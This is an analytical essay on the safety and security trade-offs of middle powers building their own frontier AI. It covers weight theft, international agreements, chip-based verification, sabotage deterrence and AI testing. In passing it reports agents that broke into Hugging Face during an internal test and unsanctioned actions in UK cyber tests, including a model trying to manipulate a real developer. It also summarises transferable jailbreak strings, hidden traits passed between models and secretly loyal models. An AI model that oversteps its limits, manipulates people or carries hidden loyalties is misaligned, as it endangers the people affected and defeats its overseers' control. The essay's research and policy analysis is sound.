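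RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It describes five security levels, and only the highest is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A frontier developer owned by a middle power would be an obvious target for such operations.

A state could offer its developer help from intelligence agencies and vetting for its staff. But a joint project would involve people from many countries, and universities and companies would share Europe's planned gigafactories. Every additional group of users makes a machine harder to protect. Governments have said much more about the chips they are buying than about how they will protect the resulting models, though they have good reason to keep the details of their security plans secret.

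Theft matters less for a developer that is far behind the frontier. Nobody needs to steal a model that is a year behind when a better one is free to download, and the weights of Switzerland's Apertus are already public. The danger grows as a national programme gets closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model, which is now about three months behind. Thieves then have one more developer to choose from and can target whichever has the weakest protection.

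Incident response requires someone on call who can shut a model down, work out from its records what it did, and warn the people it may have harmed. Developers that publish weights can only warn users and release a corrected version. A developer can build some of this without being a leader in safety. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with meaningful incident response arrangements but gives it an F for risk assessment. A state-backed developer faces an added difficulty, because a government that has promised voters a national champion will be tempted to keep the first accident quiet.

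When a government pays for a developer, an independent regulator should also judge whether the developer's model is safe. The United States learned this with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs after years of complaints that the commission was too lenient.

Current AI programmes often have the same conflict. India set up its safety institute under the IndiaAI Mission, which also funds the country's models. South Korea's belongs to a research body under the science ministry, and the ministry also runs the national model competition. In Britain, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit are part of the same department. These institutes mostly test and advise, so a developer's sponsor could ignore them.

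The European Commission has more power, because it enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. It is also a founder of EFAI, the new European research laboratory. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which could cover much of EFAI's early work, and systems used only for defence. A state-backed laboratory could therefore have a dangerous model for some time before any outside regulator had the right to examine it.

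## Why agreements get harder with more developers

Frontier developers would have much less reason to cut their own precautions if each knew its rivals were taking the same ones. That assurance requires agreement, which requires trust between each pair of developers. With *n* developers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four developers form 6 pairs and twelve form 66.

The number of governments with a frontier developer probably matters more for agreements than the number of companies, because one government can bind all the developers under its laws. The five leading American developers are all subject to US law, so a deal between the United States and China could currently cover nearly the whole frontier. That would still be true if a sixth American company joined them. A French or Japanese frontier developer would bring in a third government and raise the number of relationships between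 governments from one to three.

### What the parties would have to agree on

Sharing incident reports is the easiest task. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, every other company that tests agents had a reason to want the details. Extra members provide more accidents to learn from, and the arrangement is still useful if half the developers stay out. But a report on how a model escaped can also help someone make it happen again, so its author will want to leave out more as more governments receive it. Canada's safety institute recommends being open about test methods while withholding sensitive details about weapons and ways around safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

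Agreeing on tests before release gets harder as more governments and developers take part. A model's score can depend on the settings and on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, so everyone has to use similar methods. If four governments each test a new model from each of four developers, they run 16 tests. With twelve governments and twelve developers, the total is 144. Accepting one another's results would cut that to 12, one for each model, but each government would then have to trust foreign testers who might want their own country's developer to pass.

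A single developer can defeat a limit on dangerous capabilities by breaking it. Suppose twelve developers agree not to publish the weights of any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If just one publishes, anyone can get the model. If each developer had a 95 per cent chance of complying for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all complied would be 81 per cent with four developers and 54 per cent with twelve.

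A joint slowdown or pause is the most demanding kind of agreement, because every developer that pauses gives up income and any that refuses gains on the rest. It doesn't have to include every developer, since one that is two years behind could keep working through a six-month pause without reaching the frontier. But Moonshot's best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in early December, so a pause of that length without China could use up most of the American lead. Each national programme that gets equally close would also have to agree to a pause.

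Even people who want a slowdown worry about a rival taking the lead. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown but also said a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### When cooperation lasts

No world court can force a state to keep an AI agreement, but parties that expect to deal with each other again may keep it anyway. Suppose cheating once brings a gain of *g*. The others discover it with probability *q* and stop cooperating, which costs the cheat *L* in every later period. If *δ* is how much the cheat values the next period relative to the present one, honesty pays when

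*g* ≤ *q* × *L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

If a developer gains 3 by cheating and loses 1 in each later period if caught, and *δ* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9*q*. When inspectors catch half of all cheating, the expected loss is 4.5, so the developer does better by complying. If the same inspectors had to cover twelve developers instead of four, they might catch only a sixth of the cheating. The expected loss would then fall to 1.5, less than the gain from cheating.

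Larger groups also find it harder to work out who cheated. If someone secretly hacks one developer in a group of four, there are three suspects within the group, compared with eleven in a group of twelve. Ending cooperation in response to cheating also punishes the honest members, who may prefer to overlook one cheat if the agreement mostly works.

Frontier AI might also make the future matter less, because a state that expected a decisive lead to put it beyond retaliation would have little fear of later punishment. If *δ* fell to 0.5 in the example, a state that cheated would lose only 1 even if detection were certain, compared with a gain of 3.

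In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups find it easier to provide something that benefits all their members. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by taking a precaution that prevents 6 units of harm, which would have been spread equally over the group. In a group of four, that state avoids 1.5 units of harm itself, so it would take the precaution even if no other state did. In a group of twelve, it avoids only 0.5 units and would rather leave the precaution to others.

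Olson also observed that unequal groups can do better than equal ones. If one large state would suffer a third of the harm, it gains 2 units from the precaution no matter how many small states share the rest. Adding ten minor developers to a group led by the United States and China is therefore less damaging than it would be if all twelve were equal, as long as the two large states want the agreement.

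### Whether large states could bind the rest

A few suppliers can set rules for many buyers. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. Their group has since grown to 48 governments, and it has never needed the consent of every country that wanted a reactor.

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. The United States could license chips only to developers that test models before release, protect the weights and admit inspectors. Twelve developers would then need twelve agreements with the United States, instead of 66 with each other. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford discuss another option, in which the United States offers reliable access to frontier models in exchange for safety commitments. They think this would work best with countries that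 have something America wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. But they find that many countries don't trust American assurances or don't see catastrophic risks as urgent.

So far the United States has used this power mainly to compete with China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI, with 24 signatories that include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that Pax Silica signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

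The draft doesn't name China, and Brookings points out that the draft's wording could also cover an independent project by middle powers. An American condition might work on such a project, which would need American chips, but it would have much less effect on Moonshot or DeepSeek. Supply-chain pressure could keep a deal between the United States and China from breaking down as other states reach the frontier, but it can't replace the deal.

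### How things stand in late 2026

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland all sponsor models, but they are not members either.

The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its work is technical. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In July 2026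 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. It plans to work on AI agents next. This work lays the groundwork for agreed tests, but the network can't require a developer to take them or to delay a release.

At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below set thresholds. The signatories included the leading American companies, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. The promises are voluntary,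 and two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

AI summits have kept broad participation most easily when their declarations required little of the participants. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The Delhi summit a year later won back American support with a declaration that dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

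Talks between the United States and China began to produce results in September. At a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

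Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

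The incident channel is similarly vague. Public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. They also quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who thinks an alert system could work without much trust because both countries share the same vulnerabilities. That seems right for incident reports, which either side might send out of self-interest, but much less so for limits or a pause.

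The next step could be to agree on what developers must do before they release a system, as Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Negotiating this is at least manageable with only two governments, the US and China. Neither companies nor middle powers have a part in the talks so far. If a European developer reached the frontier and one of its models escaped, the new channel would not connect that developer to anyone.

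**The EU AI Act** is the only one of the four that legally binds frontier developers in several countries. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

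Companies can show they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories. Whether or not they signed, all of these companies must obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe. A company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, as a national developer that serves only its own government might.

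| Arrangement | Frontier and near-frontier developers outside | Sponsoring states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Companies are not members, and China's have no government there | China, India, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates |
| Seoul company commitments | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | States made no promises under them |
| US–China dialogue | All companies | Every state except the two |
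| EU AI Act | Any that keep their models off the EU market | Non-EU states, though their companies must comply when they sell in the EU |

### Checking compliance through chips

An agreement to limit training needs a way to catch secret training runs. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on. Developers would keep a log of every large training run, and inspectors would check that the records from a sample of chips matched the logs. A register of who owned each chip would keep anyone from building up a secret stock.

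Sampling works well on chips that inspectors know about. If a developer uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who pick 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They need about the same number whether the developer owns a hundred thousand chips or a million. Twelve developers need three times as many checks as four, which is manageable. It is harder to get twelve governments to let foreigners into some of their most secret buildings.

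Chips missing from the register are a much bigger problem. In six months, 10,000 hidden Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could train a model with about three times GPT-4's compute. They would draw around 15 megawatts, which could plausibly pass for a factory's power use. Today's frontier models take far more compute than that cluster could supply. But if better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, within two years the same cluster could train a model as capable as one that needs eight times as much compute today.

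A register of AI chips is feasible today because so few companies design and make the best ones. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory. According to Brookings, Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales records would therefore show most of the project's chips.

Separate chip supplies would take that away. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Brookings suggests that middle powers support chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus and develop their own chips for running models, so that no single government can stop their most important projects. Each new supply chain would make its owner harder to cut off and add factories that inspectors could enter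 only with the owner's consent. American export controls encourage this separation by giving other states a reason to stop buying American chips.

Some checks work whatever chips a developer uses. Satellites can spot a gigawatt data centre and its cooling equipment, and employees can report secret projects. States could therefore probably still verify a ban on the largest training runs, but they would struggle to verify a stricter limit that a warehouse-sized cluster could break.

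### Sabotage as deterrence

States that can't verify an agreement might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone had AI far beyond human ability might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. They could secretly corrupt a training run, hack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb it. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from starting such a project.

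Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this already holds between the leading powers. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to be reassured.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, relying on what its spies can learn about progress that may be gradual. Developers also have good reason to protect themselves against hackers and thieves, and better security makes sabotage less reliable for rivals.

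Additional participants could strengthen the threat against a bid for dominance. If each rival had an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping the bid, the bid would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving one rival but only a 17 per cent chance of surviving five. In practice, though, each rival might wait for another to take the risk.

More developers would also mean more false alarms. If each state has to judge whether every other state is about to attack, two states make two judgements, four make 12 and twelve make 132. If each judgement had a 1 per cent chance a year of leading to a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one would be 2 per cent with two states, 11 per cent with four and 73 per cent with twelve. The 1 per cent is only illustrative, and the calculation includes allies, such as France and Germany, that are very unlikely to attack each other. After a covert attack, a victim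 with several possible enemies might also retaliate against the wrong one.

The threat of sabotage could therefore still work with a third or fourth frontier power, particularly if the newcomers were allies of one of the first two. Among a dozen rivals, it would be very dangerous. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres showed that a regional power can damage nearby facilities, but few middle powers could stop a project in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Most would be more vulnerable to sabotage than capable of it, so a government that built a frontier model for its own security would also have to defend it against states that feared what it might become.

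## How independent developers could make AI safer

In the race models, an extra developer mainly puts pressure on the others. But that developer could also keep one government or company from becoming too powerful, and its AI system might work when the others failed.

### Limiting the power of one state or company

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to that person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later models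 they help build. Or a small group could keep the best models for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

A second developer with a comparable model would help most against a group with exclusive access to advanced AI, because the group's opponents would have good AI too. It would also make secret loyalties in AI models less dangerous if the armed forces bought from several developers and used some models to check others. It would do little to stop a leader who controlled both the army and the country's developers.

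Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western efforts would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this very uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers because developers with fewer rivals would take more care. Both arguments can be right, so choosing between them depends on whether an accident or a seizure of power is the greater danger.

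A developer has to be close to the frontier to limit the leader's power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a future in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next. That project could share its power, but nobody could force it to. If progress became ten times as fast, a developer one year behind would in effect be ten years behind at today's pace. The national programmes furthest behind, which put the least pressure on the leaders to be less cautious, would therefore also do the least to limit their power.

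The five leading American developers check one another less than their number suggests, because they are all subject to the same government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration began deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but choosing who can use the models is still a considerable power.

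A French or Japanese frontier developer would put some of that power under a third government. But it could also make that country's president or prime minister more powerful, especially if the state owned the developer. This danger is greater in the Gulf, where one of the likelier new frontier developers would answer to rulers whom voters cannot remove.

A joint project by several democracies would be harder for one leader to capture. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend protections that don't depend on the number of developers, such as rules against models helping with a coup and outside audits for secret loyalties.

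### Whether different models have different flaws

If every hospital and power company relied on the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all at once. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared system can do harm even if it is the most accurate one available. Suppose two employers choose from the same applicants. If they share a ranking, the second employer gets the runner-up, and any mistake in the ranking affects them both. If the second employer used a separate ranking, even a slightly less accurate one, the added information might help the two hire better people overall. Each employer may still prefer the more accurate ranking. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026)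 summarises their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user while leaving society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Another country's model would help only if it made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. In one group of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

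More accurate models made more similar errors. In one group of models, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both came from the same company, and more than 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a larger group of open models, the two effects were about the same size. As a new developer's models catch up in accuracy, their errors might therefore become less independent of other models' errors.

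These figures probably overstate how many real flaws the models share. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would agree more often than chance. The questions also come from a test with known mistakes in its answer key, and good models will agree when the key is wrong. As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues, whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement a researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare.

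*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as causes. But even excellent forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because they would all be wrong when something unlikely happened.

A simple calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose a company uses two models to look for dangerous flaws in its software. If they miss shares *p* and *q* of the flaws, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

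*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first model in this example misses 10 per cent.

| Second model | Share it misses alone | Correlation with the first model | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 10 per cent | 0 | 1 per cent |
| Equally good and very similar | 10 per cent | 0.8 | 8.2 per cent |
| Weaker but different | 20 per cent | 0.3 | 5.6 per cent |

A weaker model that makes different mistakes from the model it checks can be a better second check than a top model that makes the same ones. To provide such a check, a national programme would do better to try new training data or a new architecture than to copy the leading developers.

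Models that learn from each other may also share weaknesses. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), searched for strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, though much less often on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models partly because one of the open-weight models, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

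Some traits can pass between models without anyone noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only if both models had started from the same or very similar weights. A national developer that adapts Alibaba's Qwen and then trains it on Qwen's answers could pick up hidden traits in the same way, perhaps including a secret loyalty. This gives South Korea a safety reason for its rule against foreign weights, under which Naver was eliminated from the national competition.

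### Testing models without building one

A state with its own experts can find out what foreign models can do without relying on the developers' word. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this since 2023 without a frontier model of its own. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at multi-step cyberattacks.

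In late July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts to attack simulated company networks. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

The AI Security Institute also tests Chinese models. It found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

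*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and notes that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. AISI's record shows that a state can evaluate frontier models without building one, as long as developers let it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make developers submit their models for testing. In September Anthropic reportedly declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models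 with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

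A British frontier developer would not have given AISI the right to examine Anthropic's models. Britain could have offered American testers access to that developer's models in return, or threatened to refuse it. But a law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would also give Britain leverage, at far lower cost.

Testing a finished model can come too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A state with its own developer could monitor that developer's work at every stage, but it would still need American companies' cooperation to see what happened inside those companies.

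Britain is trying to use its expertise to influence international rules. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes G20 countries will agree in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other countries can draw on its expertise.

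The compact is only a proposal, and AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". That fits Britain's position in September quite well. But the capability Brookings recommends building is in industrial AI, robotics and shared infrastructure.

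### Do safety warnings protect the leading companies?

In its June note, the French AI and Digital Council accuses large technology companies of using warnings about catastrophic risk to justify their control over AI and the income from it. It adds that the campaign against open models makes independent audits harder and restricts access to tools for fighting child sexual abuse material and disinformation.

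The suspicion has some basis, since the leading companies gain when governments restrict cheaper rivals. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups can support the same rule for different reasons. Baptists supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they objected to drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. Similarly, the safety arguments for restricting AI developers could be right even if the leading companies profit from the restrictions.

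AISI is also worried, though it has no model to sell. In a November letter to Burnham, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Its July tests embarrassed Anthropic, one of the companies that should benefit from alarm under the Council's theory. Anthropic played down the danger of the Fable 5 bypass in June, when it was losing customers because of alarm. The Council also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's distrust of open-weight models, but Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023.

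AISI has its own interests too. Its government recently announced another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, and AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines. It told Burnham that it remained "highly uncertain" whether AI would advance faster than people's ability to control it. Its findings show that the risks are more than marketing, but not how large those risks are or who should be allowed to build frontier models. Someone could accept all of AISI's warnings and still think it more dangerous to leave the technology to two governments.

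The Council is partly right about audits. Anyone can test a model with public weights, whereas AISI's early access to closed models depended on a decision in Washington. But the weights alone don't reveal the training data.

### A public laboratory under less commercial pressure

A public laboratory has no investors to satisfy, so it could use more of its compute for safety and hold back a model without losing sales. It could also publish its safety methods for other developers to use.

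Much of this work doesn't require a frontier model. EFAI, the new European laboratory, could support a great deal of safety research on open-weight models with a tenth of its planned computing time. That would be 10 million GPU-hours a year, more than it took to train the larger version of Switzerland's Apertus. Researchers do need a frontier model to study abilities that no open-weight model has yet. A public frontier developer could also try expensive precautions in a full-size training run and publish what they cost.

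OpenAI shows how hard it is for such a laboratory to stay free of commercial pressure once it wants to lead. It began in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not need to earn a financial return. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, because it needed far more for compute than donations could provide. A government could pay for the compute instead, but ministers who spent $125 billion a year, as in Leicht's proposal, would expect results.

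Governments can create pressure to hurry too. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers at one of its contractors had warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail. The shuttle broke apart and all seven people aboard died. NASA had no shareholders, but the official inquiry found that it had been under pressure to keep to an ambitious launch schedule. A national AI project with a promised release date and an election approaching could face similar pressure.

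### What each benefit requires

| Benefit | What a state needs | Is a frontier developer necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing one government or company from having the only very powerful AI | A model close to the frontier and outside that government's control | Yes |
| A second model with different flaws | Compute, and its own training data or architecture | No, though a much weaker model will miss more |
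| Finding dangerous abilities in foreign models | Specialists, compute and access to the models | No |
| Influence over safety rules | Expertise, a seat at the table and something to offer, such as a large market | No, though it would help in bargaining |
| Safety research for everyone to use | Researchers, compute and open-weight models | Only for the newest abilities and full-size trials, and access to another developer's model might be enough |

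Only one of these benefits, balancing the power of other states, clearly requires a frontier developer. As long as that developer depended on American chips, it could limit American power only as far as the US government allowed.

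## How states could gain security without building their own

A state that mainly fears being cut off from frontier AI has cheaper options than building its own model. It can obtain a promise of access, ensure that cutting it off would also hurt whoever did it, keep a substitute ready, or share a developer with other states. These options differ in how well they would have worked in June 2026 and in whether they would leave the world with fewer separate frontier efforts.

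### Guaranteed access

Four days after the June cut-off, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, as Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, according to The National, and supporters presented the scheme as a way to stay ahead of China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but nothing binding came of it, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

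Since then, foreign organisations have mostly gained access case by case. By early July, Anthropic was again working with the administration on Project Glasswing, which was due to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The agreement took months to negotiate and did not include the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

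The White House also has a trusted partner programme, which gives companies early access to new models, but outsiders understand little about it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The threshold that determines which models the US government may preview under the June executive order is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out, so allies can't tell in advance which models they will have to wait for.

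In November the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They promised to do more to keep adversaries from stealing or illegally acquiring sensitive AI technology. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow. Better protection might make Washington more willing to share its models, though sharing them is not a stated aim of the declaration.

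Access can also come with conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. The European Commission wants a regular technology dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models, but its spokesman told Axios that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

### Making a guarantee hold

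The US government can still revoke any of this access, and would be most tempted to do so in a serious dispute. In September the White House interrupted British testers' access to new models, then reversed the decision in October, as Butcher recounts in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

A contract with the developer doesn't guarantee a state continued access. Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving foreigners in June, whatever its contracts said, and courts generally excuse a company that stops because its government ordered it to. A guarantee has to bind the developer's government, or leave the customer with something that still works after that government withdraws access.

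A notice period would be the simplest improvement. The June controls lasted 18 days, so if Washington had owed its allies 30 days' notice, their access would never have stopped. But Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies and would probably have called June an emergency. A narrower promise might be more realistic, such as keeping hospitals, power companies and national cyber agencies connected while the governments consult.

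A treaty would make the promise harder to drop, though not impossible. The treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Another precedent is the exemption from licences for many defence exports that the United States gave Australia and Britain in 2024, after both had tightened their own export rules. A similar exemption for AI models would give allies a legal right instead of a favour. But the defence exemption excludes some technologies, and officials would be tempted to exclude the best models in the same way.

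Penalties could help too, if they fell on the government that broke the promise. The parties could agree in advance that an unjustified cut-off would entitle the other side to impose tariffs equal in value to the damage. They would then argue about whether a cut-off was justified, since trade agreements usually let governments make exceptions for national security.

The strongest guarantee would be a copy of the weights in the buyer's country, together with chips to run it. Software suppliers already deposit source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier stops supporting the product. An AI developer could likewise deposit encrypted weights and let the buyer use them if access ended without the agreed notice.

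Running a foreign developer's model in a data centre in the customer's country protects against a cut-off only if the customer can get the decryption key without the developer's approval. During the Cold War the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe but kept control of the codes, and an AI developer could control a model abroad in the same way. If the developer gave the customer the key, the customer could keep running the model through a cut-off. The US government might still call this a breach of its export laws and block further chip sales to the customer.

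Developers also have good reason to refuse. Every extra copy is another target for thieves, and a customer with the key could remove the model's safeguards. Once updates stopped, open-weight models would probably catch up with the stored model within months.

### Mutual dependence

A state is harder to coerce if it controls something the United States needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea does with its memory factories. Neither side has to promise to keep supplying the other, because each would lose more than it gained by stopping.

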